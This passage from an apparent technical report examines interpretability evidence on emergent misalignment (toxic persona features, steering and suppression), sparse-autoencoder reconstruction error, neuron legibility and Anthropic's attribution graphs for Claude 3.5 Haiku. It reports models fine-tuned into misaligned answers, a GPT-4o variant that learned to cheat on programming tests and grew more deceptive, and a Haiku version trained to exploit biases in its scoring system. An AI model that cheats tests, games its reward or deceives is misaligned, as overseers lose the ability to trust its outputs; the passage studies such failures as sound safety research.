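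Features that weakened during fine-tuning also affect misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. The one that fell furthest is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. OpenAI distinguishes such "protective features" from the persona features, which it calls "active drivers", because many of the protective ones caused little misalignment when researchers weakened them in the original model.

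In some models, the misbehaviour nearly stops if researchers suppress the toxic persona, and it also nearly stops if they restore the assistant persona, which makes it hard to name a single cause. Similarly, a fire may spread because one person lit it and another had turned off the sprinklers. Both acts pass the but-for test, and a report that mentions only one of them is incomplete.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated OpenAI's method on four open models and found several effective features in each. Of 126 candidates, 25 made an aligned model misaligned. Randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never did, so merely disturbing the model does not explain the effect. But how strongly a feature caused misalignment did not predict how well it could suppress it. In two of the four models, the feature that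 caused the most misalignment did not consistently suppress it across models trained on different subjects.

| Intervention on a misaligned model | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the misalignment direction (Soligo and colleagues, relayed by Nadaf) | 17% | 0.25% |
| Removing the medical model's own direction (Li and colleagues) | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model (Li and colleagues) | 4.5% | 15.3% |
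| Resetting five heads, medical advice (Haseeb and Tahir) | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Resetting five heads, financial advice (Haseeb and Tahir) | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Resetting five heads, sports advice (Haseeb and Tahir) | 41.7% | 11.1% |
| Strengthening an assistant feature in Llama, medical advice (Vetter and colleagues) | 22.9% | 1.7% |

The studies used different questions and judges, so the rates are comparable only within a study.

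### Controlling a behaviour and having caused it

Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that it caused the behaviour in the fine-tuned model. One difficulty is that steering can push a model to a more extreme state than the fine-tuning it is meant to explain. In Gemma 3 27B, Vetter and colleagues steered the aligned model with a single feature and got 62% misaligned answers, while fine-tuning had produced at most 35%.

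Suppression has the same problem. Suppose a feature's activity is 1 in the original model and 3 after fine-tuning. The but-for question is what the fine-tuned model would do if the activity went back to 1. Subtracting 5 takes it to −2, which is lower than it ever was in the original model, and good behaviour at −2 doesn't show how the model would behave at 1. Wang and colleagues chose the strongest subtraction that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less, a limit unrelated to how much fine-tuning had raised the feature's activity. Soligo and colleagues removed a direction completely, which avoids choosing an arbitrary strength but still doesn't restore the original value.

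OpenAI's method of selecting features adds to the doubt. The toxic persona ranked only tenth by increase in activity, and none of the nine features that rose more made the final list. The researchers chose among the 1,000 candidates by how much misalignment each could cause when used to steer the model. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), two of the original study's researchers, acknowledge that the features that change most do not necessarily cause the behaviour, and that the method can miss the most relevant ones.

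They propose estimating what each feature contributed to a particular answer:

contribution ≈ sensitivity × (activity − average activity)

Sensitivity is how much one more unit of a feature would raise the answer's log-probability. In an invented example, feature A has a sensitivity of 3 but is at its average level, so it contributed nothing. Feature B has a sensitivity of 1 and is 2 units above its average, so it contributed about 2. If an investigator steers with 2 units of each, A adds 6 and B adds 2, so the test wrongly identifies A.

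Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied this to a model trained on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts. Ranking features by estimated contribution found more effective ones than ranking them by change in activity. It still produced many features, and they again confirmed the features' effects by steering. The estimate also assumes that sensitivity stays roughly constant as the activity changes, which is often false in neural networks.

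The top feature in this ranking, which responds to provocative political writing, also ranked first for a different failure, in which a model wrongly endorses a user's beliefs. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. A feature that strongly affects both failures can't by itself explain why a model had one and not the other.

Higher activity in the toxic persona feature doesn't guarantee misbehaviour either. Activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, though the models still scored 0% on OpenAI's misalignment test. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% too, although it had become more deceptive in other ways. Wang and colleagues reasonably see the rise as a possible early warning. It is weaker as evidence of cause, because an investigator could find raised activity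 in a model that had done nothing harmful on the questions at issue.

A general persona also does not explain which questions get harmful answers. Li and colleagues compared the original model's activations on each test question with its activations on the fine-tuning data. The closer a question was to that data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73. Models simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. An explanation of one incident must include why the model misbehaved on that prompt, and a constant push at every token does not account for this.

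The effect of removing directions also depends on when they are removed. Before fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Nadaf had it read identical answers, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and extracted a small set of directions from the difference. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random ones had almost no effect. Removing them after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf concludes that the model needs the directions to develop the misbehaviour, but that they account for only about a third of it afterwards. Removing them during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have blocked everything the fine-tuning taught, not only its generalisation to other topics.

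### The cause in the model and the cause of the model

A direction is a cause inside the model that helps explain how it produced a given answer. The fine-tuning data is an earlier cause, which explains why that direction became so active. Both explanations can be correct, but they lead to different remedies. A developer could monitor the direction, which might catch the next misaligned model, or remove the bad data, which would avoid creating that model.

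The evidence that the data is a cause is more direct, because researchers can train the same model on matched datasets and compare the results. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in sets of 6,000, misalignment appeared with 25% bad health advice but required 75% insecure code. The form of the data also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Nadaf could not reproduce the effect of presenting insecure code as teaching material. The Qwen model gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the ordinary version.

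Surface properties of the data can mislead investigators too. Wang and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to reverse almost all of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick reversal in other models, but traces it largely to differences in the length of the training answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again cycle repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

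Some of the causes predate fine-tuning, since the persona features come from the base model. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features, and found many about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material produced misaligned responses up to 10.8% of the time. They could not test whether such documents had created the features, because that would have required repeating part of the original training without them.

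## What sparse autoencoders leave out of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

OpenAI could find the toxic persona feature only because its SAE had learned it. If the direction had been missing from the dictionary, it would have ended up in the reconstruction error, the part of the model's activations that the SAE fails to reproduce, and a search through the features would have missed it. In October 2024, Engels and colleagues began a line of research into this error, which they called dark matter, by asking whether it has any structure. They studied three open models released that year: Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

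### Predicting the error from the activation

The researchers took SAEs that others had already trained on these models. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, and dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. For each one they computed the reconstruction error:

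SaeError(x) = x − Sae(x)

The remainder e in the SAE formula is the part of the activation that the SAE's reconstruction, Sae(x), leaves out. Like the activation, e has a size and a direction.

Engels and colleagues first tried to predict the size, using a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation:

‖SaeError(x)‖² ≈ a · x

The weights, a, were fitted to 150,000 of the activations and tested on the other 97,000. The weighted sum explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size, but did worse in the first few and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the activation's size, did much worse in most layers.

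They then tried to predict the whole error, direction included, by multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix:

SaeError(x) ≈ Bx

This captured between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. The two results are different, because an investigator can predict the size of an SAE's error without knowing its direction.

It is surprising that the second prediction works at all. It probably works because SAEs miss some features entirely. If the dictionary has no entry for a concept, the concept's direction is still present in x, so a matrix can extract it and include it in the predicted error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) relays an example from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

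Shrinkage can't fully explain why a matrix can predict SAE error. SAEs tend to reconstruct activations slightly too small, by about 10% in the Gemma SAEs, and a matrix could predict that kind of error by copying a fraction of the activation x. If shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point in almost exactly the same direction as x, but Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.5.

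They call the part of the error that the matrix predicts linear error, and the rest nonlinear error. To measure the nonlinear part, they add the predicted error to the SAE's reconstruction and ask how much of the original activation is still missing:

FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(x, Sae(x) + Bx)

R² is the share of the variation in x that the sum in brackets captures. FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is here the share of the variation in activations that neither the SAE nor a linear correction can recover.

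Linear error can be predicted but is still unexplained, because B was fitted to the errors themselves and has no list of concepts that a person could read. B does show that the autoencoder is missing something, and roughly where in activation space to look for it.

### What a wider dictionary recovers

The obvious remedy for missing features is a larger dictionary. Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths, meaning different numbers of features in the dictionary, while keeping the number of features active on each token roughly fixed. In the middle layers they examined (layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model), wider SAEs had less linear error, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. Invented figures show the pattern:

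| Share of the variance in activations (invented) | Narrow SAE | Wider SAE | Widest SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed by features | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| Linear error | 13% | 8% | 3% |
| Nonlinear error | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Share of the error that is linear | 52% | 40% | 20% |

If the pattern continued, no dictionary at this sparsity, however wide, could reconstruct more than 88% of the variance. When the researchers extrapolated the total error to very large widths, it levelled off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain too and the limit would be slightly below 88%. OpenAI researchers had already found that the error of their own SAEs approached a floor above zero as the dictionaries grew.

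Larger SAEs also tend to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error on that token well. The prediction became less accurate as the size gap grew, but it remained good. An investigator whose SAE reconstructs the crucial token badly is therefore unlikely to gain much by switching to a larger one.

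Why would part of the error resist more features? Engels and colleagues suggest that the total error has three sources:

SaeError(x) = absent features + dense part + introduced error

Absent features are missing from the SAE's dictionary, but a wider SAE can learn them. The dense part is anything in the activation that isn't a sum of a few directions, such as noise or a more complicated kind of representation. Introduced error arises when the SAE gives a feature in its dictionary the wrong strength or a slightly wrong direction. "Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" suggests that nonlinear error is mostly introduced error. If so, much of the dark matter comes from the SAE itself rather than from undiscovered mechanisms in the model.

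To test the idea, they treated SAE reconstructions as if they were real activations, so they knew exactly which features were present. They then added noise to these activations and to the SAE's reconstructions of them. The estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the reconstructions and at 0.14 with the noise in the activations. But the same method failed on activations assembled from random directions, so the result depends on how closely the artificial activations resemble real ones.

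Other attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had mixed success. A slower, more careful procedure for choosing the features on each token cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% of the linear error for an SAE trained on that, and its features were harder to interpret. SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into a layer predicted up to about 10% of that layer's total error, which would slightly help someone tracing a circuit.

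The case against relying on scale is only suggestive, because it rests on extrapolation from middle layers. In the four other layers reported, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the autoencoders got wider. It also fell when more features were allowed to be active at once, but an explanation that needs several hundred features for each token is hard to read and makes it harder to name one cause.

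### Small errors with large effects

An SAE can capture most of the variance and still miss a behaviour, partly because variance is a squared quantity. If an SAE misses 4% of the variance, its error is typically 20% as long as the activation (measured from the average), because 0.2² = 0.04. If it misses 1%, the error is still typically 10% as long.

Suppose an activation has length 10 and the SAE's reconstruction misses it by an error of length 2. Suppose also that a harmful token's lead over a safe one is the activation's dot product with a vector of length 1. The reconstruction gives a lead of −0.5, so judging by the features alone, the model should write the safe token. The error can change that lead by between −2 and +2. If it adds 0.8, the lead becomes 0.3 and the model writes the harmful token for reasons the SAE's features don't explain.

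How likely this is depends on the error's direction. In a space of 2,500 dimensions, an error of length 2 in a random direction would typically change the lead by about 0.04 (2 divided by the square root of 2,500). An error that tends to lie along directions the model uses could change the lead much more.

Wes Gurnee raised this concern earlier in 2024. As Engels and colleagues recount, Gurnee replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions and compared the damage with that from random changes of the same size. The reconstructions did roughly two to four and a half times as much damage, and Gurnee called the errors pathological. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel then questioned the comparison, because moving one activation towards another real one also disturbs a model more than moving it in a random direction. Random changes may therefore do unusually little damage for their size.

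*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) pointed out a flaw in that standard too. Researchers move one activation towards another by adding the difference between them, which subtracts part of the original activation and so causes some of the damage. Lee and Heimersheim built a comparison that doesn't use the original activation, and against it the SAE errors were no longer unusually damaging.

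This seems to settle the narrower question, at least for GPT-2, but the errors still matter to an investigator. They may change an answer even if they do no more damage than a fair comparison would predict for their size. Gurnee also measured larger effects than the random-direction calculation suggests, and those measurements hold even if the errors should not be called "pathological".

Engels and colleagues measured how each kind of error affects Gemma 2 9B's loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the tokens that actually come next. They replaced the activation at layer 20 with the SAE's reconstruction, then added back either the linear or the nonlinear error and recorded how much of the lost performance returned. Each error recovered about as much as expected for its size, though the linear error perhaps recovered slightly more. The nonlinear error therefore affects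 predictions about as much, for its size, as the linear error, which probably contains missing features.

This result doesn't show that the model uses the nonlinear error as a mechanism. If most of the error is the SAE's mistake, adding it back corrects that mistake, which would also improve the loss.

The usual way of reporting loss also makes SAEs look better than they are. O'Neill and colleagues define "loss recovered" as follows:

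loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

"Loss with zeros" is the model's loss when researchers replace the activation with zeros, which ruins its predictions. For example, if the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE is 2.5 and the loss with zeros is 12, the SAE recovers 95% of the gap between 12 and 2.0. Yet the rise from 2.0 to 2.5 is a serious deterioration, because it cuts the typical probability of the correct token from about 14% to 8%.

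*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) proposed measuring the damage from inserting an SAE by comparing the resulting model with weaker models. Inserting one of the best SAEs then available usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. O'Neill and colleagues relay a similar figure for GPT-4, where a 16-million-feature SAE raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. These figures are for one SAE at one layer, and an explanation that follows a computation through several layers needs several SAEs.

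### Narrower dictionaries and simpler detectors

One response is to train each SAE on a narrower range of text. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs at layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models using only medical text, about 195,000 questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma SAEs and left less linear error. They also had features for specific ideas such as infectious mononucleosis, while the general SAE's features included one for the word "often".

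The nonlinear error did not shrink in the same way. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, but they also report a higher FVU_nonlinear, which is a share of the original activation's variance. Taken at face value, this means that specialising reduced the error from absent features but slightly increased the nonlinear error. Specialising also requires an investigator to know which subject matter was involved before choosing the training data. O'Neill and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on general text had no features for refusal, while SAEs trained on chats did. If a chat model failed to refuse when it should have, the general SAE would have lacked the most relevant concept.

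In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether SAE features help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, particularly prompts unlike those used to build the detector. They compared the features with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The probes did better and needed little compute, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

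Dark matter could account for part of this gap. If w holds a probe's weights, its score splits into two parts:

w · x = w · Sae(x) + w · SaeError(x)

A probe on the full activation can use evidence of harmful intent that the SAE fails to reconstruct, whereas a detector that sees only the SAE's features cannot. This may explain why the detector generalises worse, but a detector restricted to a few features may also generalise badly for other reasons. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion on a wider range of tasks. Simple methods without SAEs matched them even at spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, where SAEs had at first looked promising. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers add that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

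Research from 2026 gives further reasons to distrust a good reconstruction score. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the ones they recovered were the most common. A feature behind a rare kind of misbehaviour is unlikely to be among these. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs trained from different random starting points can still learn dictionaries barely more alike than chance after reconstruction appears to have stopped improving. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that SAEs fitted to networks with random parameters often score about as well on reconstruction and interpretability as SAEs fitted to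 trained networks.

In *Position* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues try to reconcile these results with the cases in which SAEs have been useful. They argue that SAEs may work poorly for acting on concepts researchers already know but well for discovering concepts they don't. Harmful intent is a known concept, since researchers can label examples of it in advance, whereas the toxic persona had to be discovered. On this view, an investigator can reasonably use an SAE to find possible causes and then test them by other means.

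Some newer methods aim to reproduce a model's computation as well as its activations. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) proposes replacing every attention and MLP component of GPT-2 with transcoders, SAE variants that learn to produce a component's output from its input. One transcoder imitates how attention determines which tokens to attend to, another imitates what it copies from them, and a third imitates the MLP blocks. This would bring attention into the explanation, but each replacement introduces an error that becomes part of the next one's input.

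### The argument that neurons are already legible

Dark matter exists because researchers replace the activation with an approximation. If the network's own neurons were readable, they could skip that step. An MLP neuron adds its activity, n, times one fixed list of numbers, w, to the residual stream:

MLP output = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₘwₘ

This resembles the formula for an SAE but has no error term, because it is the computation the model itself performs. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, which superposition appeared to explain.

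In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire who had helped establish that view, argued that it was mistaken. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits the early evidence, most of which came from the image-recognition network InceptionV1. The best-known example was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained the network with more modern architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

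Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that treat each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many apparent oddities turned out to have grown from a single starting point. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and whether weak activity is included.

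In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activity in those groups, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of what neurons do. Given only a description, another model could predict a neuron's strong activity well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing that neuron. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated jobs.

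Critics doubt that this makes models much easier to understand. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's, because someone could know what nearly every neuron responds to and still not know how millions of them combine to produce a decision.

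The number of neurons that combine to produce an output appears to grow with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models to find how many neurons each must keep on every token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the required share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of conventional models, by factors of 1.4 to about 6. These counts concern a model's general performance and don't mean that 286,000 neurons decided any particular token. Still, they suggest that making a model's parts legible will not reduce the number that contribute to an output.

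*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a compatible result from a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. To make a model get a fact wrong, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be distributed across many neurons and still be readable, and an investigator who could read every contributor to a harmful output might still find that none of them was a but-for cause. In *Part 2*, neurons helped auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness DeepMind had already found in SAE features.

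Both camps could be right, each about a different part of the network. Linsefors argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026) that models probably pack extra features into the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not into the MLP neurons. The SAEs whose nonlinear error Engels and colleagues tracked across widths were trained on the residual stream. Legible neurons would therefore not remove that error. They would let researchers avoid it when explaining what MLP blocks compute, but attention would still need a separate explanation.

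### Using the figure in an investigation

If a developer reports that its SAEs leave 12% of the variance unexplained, that figure is an average over many tokens of ordinary text. An incident may depend on a single token in an unusual context, where the error could be much larger, as it was on the scrambled malware request that Ameisen and colleagues studied. An investigator with access to the model can calculate the exact error on that token by subtracting SAE(x) from x, then include it as an error node in a diagram of the model's computation.

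The effect of the exact error still has to be tested, even when the figure for dark matter is small. One way is to rerun the model on the same text with Sae(x) in place of x. If the harmful token is no longer the top prediction, the SAE's features are not enough to produce the failure, however much variance they capture. If it is still the top prediction, the missing part was not necessary at that layer, at least in this artificial run. Neither result identifies what the missing part represents.

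A large share of unexplained variance doesn't rule out a causal finding either. Investigators can subtract one feature from the activation and leave everything else unchanged, including the SAE's error. If the harmful output then disappears, they have evidence that the feature was necessary, even if the SAE explains only 70% of the variance. They can't conclude that the feature was the only cause, because an unidentified direction in the other 30% might pass the same test.

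## How much of Claude 3.5 Haiku the published case studies explained

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that tried to trace how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, rather than just what one of its layers represents. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight production model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that the method gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but say this is difficult to quantify.

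### From a substitute model to a graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that led a model to one output token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it in five steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a set of features that imitates the model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features.
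2. They put these features in place of the MLP blocks, which gives a substitute model.
3. For the prompt under study, they copy the attention patterns from the original model's run and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. Each correction becomes an error node.
4. They draw an arrow from each node to every later node that it directly affects. The arrow's strength is the first node's activity times the weight connecting the two.
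5. They prune the graph, which means removing the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output.

After the third step, the substitute model's output matches the original's exactly, but only because the error nodes supply everything the features miss, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the answer.

To decide what to prune, the researchers scale the arrows into each node so that their absolute sizes add up to 1. They then multiply the shares along each path to the output and add up the paths:

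B = A + A² + A³ + …

Here A holds the scaled arrows, A² covers paths of two arrows, and so on. If one feature supplies 50% of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 40% of the output's input, that path adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the first feature's influence on the output. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that pushed against the answer also counts as influential.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. The default pruning keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which typically cuts nodes by a factor of 10 and arrows by a factor of 500. Researchers then group related features by hand. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When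 the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

### What each coverage figure counts

The two papers give several figures for how much they explain, and most of them describe the small research model.

| Figure | What it counts | Model |
|---|---|---|
| About 25% | Prompts that gave the researchers satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
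| 21.7% | Reconstruction error in the MLP outputs | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| 11.5% | Reconstruction error in the MLP outputs | 18-layer model |
| 50% | Test prompts on which the substitute model, without error nodes, has the same top answer | 18-layer model |
| 0.61 | Influence that runs from prompt to output through features alone (replacement score, one prompt) | 18-layer model |
| 0.80 | Input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes (completeness score, same prompt) | 18-layer model |
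| About 80% | Completeness that remains after pruning | 18-layer model |

The replacement and completeness scores can differ a lot on the same graph. Suppose an output depends on a chain of four steps, and at each step 80% of the input comes from features or prompt tokens and 20% from error nodes. Completeness is 0.80, because each step is 80% explained. The replacement score is only 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, because it measures the share of influence that can be traced from the output back to the prompt without reaching an error node. A longer chain would lower the replacement score without changing completeness.

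Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The cross-layer version scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The version with separate features for each layer, which tends to produce longer chains, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score matters more to an investigator who wants to trace a failure back to something in the prompt.

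The test behind the 50% figure is stricter in one way, because a single error anywhere in the substitute model can change its answer, but lenient in another, because the substitute model can reach the same answer through a different computation. The researchers tested only prompts that the original model had completed correctly, with less than 80% confidence, so the figure does not measure how often the substitute model would reproduce a mistake.

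Multiplying a quarter of prompts by 50% matching answers, 0.61 of influence and 80% kept after pruning gives 6%, but this is not a meaningful estimate of how much of Haiku the method explains. The figures come from two models and different sets of prompts, and they aren't independent, because a prompt that yields insight probably has a better graph than average. Some also overlap. Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph, so multiplying by the share kept could count the same gap twice.

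Comparing the figures across models is risky too. Haiku's reconstruction error is nearly twice that of the small model, yet Ameisen and colleagues chose Haiku to illustrate addition because its features showed clearer patterns.

These figures don't show that the original model works the way the graph suggests. To test that, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the small model on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good but allows serious errors in individual cases. In a broader test, they changed activations in both the original and the substitute model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

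A path that supplies little of the influence on an answer can still change it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, including one toward chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". Most of the influence came from features for ordinary cooking, and the path through features for the scoring biases was weak. Even so, strongly suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

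### Selection of success cases

Lindsey and colleagues published cases in which the method had worked. They describe these cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and acknowledge that the limits of their tools bias the sample. They tried to choose the cases before running the experiments that tested them, and they fixed the labels and groupings of features before measuring the effects. These precautions help prevent researchers from selecting cases for their experimental results, but researchers could still select cases because the graphs were readable.

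Selecting readable graphs can make single causes look more common than they are. Suppose a laboratory examines 200 failures, of which 100 have one dominant mechanism and 100 result from many small contributions. If the method gives insight into 45 of the first group and 5 of the second, it gives insight into a quarter of all the failures. But 90% of those 50 failures have one dominant mechanism, compared with half of the original 200.

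Even the published cases seldom had only one mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues found several paths working in parallel for almost every prompt they investigated, and they call the complexity of the model's responses their most consistent finding. Since the selection of cases for publication probably favoured simple ones, the prompts they couldn't explain are likely to be at least as complicated.

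### A false answer about a familiar name

The paper's best-supported explanation of a failure concerns hallucination, in which a model invents information. Lindsey and colleagues first asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, a fictitious person, plays. Haiku replied that it couldn't find a record of him. In the graph, the start of this reply traced back to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any user-assistant conversation activate this group, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group's activation.

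When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate a group of "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball". The researchers tested this account by changing each group's activity, and the results mostly supported it.

| Name in the question | Change to the features | Most likely replies |
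|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Start of a refusal, 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" strengthened | Chess, 51%; start of a refusal, 9% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" suppressed | Chess, 39% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball, 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" strengthened | Start of a refusal, 54%; basketball, 34% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" strengthened | Basketball, 99% |

The last row contradicts a simple version of the account, in which treating Jordan's name as unfamiliar is enough to make Haiku decline. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that further strengthening these features broke the model before it produced a refusal.

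The researchers then studied an error that Haiku made without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he hadn't written. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team, it declined. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, although more weakly than for Jordan, and none was active for Batson. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed the default refusal even though it didn't have the answer.

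Interventions on both prompts fit this explanation. Suppressing the "known answer" features on the Karpathy prompt increased the activity of the "can't answer" features and eventually made Haiku decline. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batson prompt had the opposite effect, but gradually. At a moderate setting, Haiku described Batson as a researcher but still declined to name a paper. At three times that strength, it invented a work called "The Batson Principle", about ethics in business.

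This is fairly good evidence that recognising the name contributed to the error, although it has the same weakness as the toxic persona experiments. An unfamiliar name would presumably have left the "known answer" features inactive, but Lindsey and colleagues pushed them to minus five and minus ten times their original activity. They acknowledge that they needed high strengths, and take this as a sign that they had identified only part of the mechanism.

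The explanation also covers only why Haiku answered instead of declining. Haiku probably guessed a plausible title based on Karpathy's field, but the researchers didn't test this. They also don't know how Haiku distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't, beyond recognising a name, so it is still unclear where the misplaced confidence came from.

An investigator could easily have missed the mechanism, because the "can't answer" features were nearly inactive on the Karpathy prompt and an attribution graph normally shows only active features. Lindsey and colleagues discovered the default refusal by comparing two almost identical questions, one with a famous name and one with an invented name. Someone investigating an incident would have to guess which comparison to make.

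### A harmful reply with several causes

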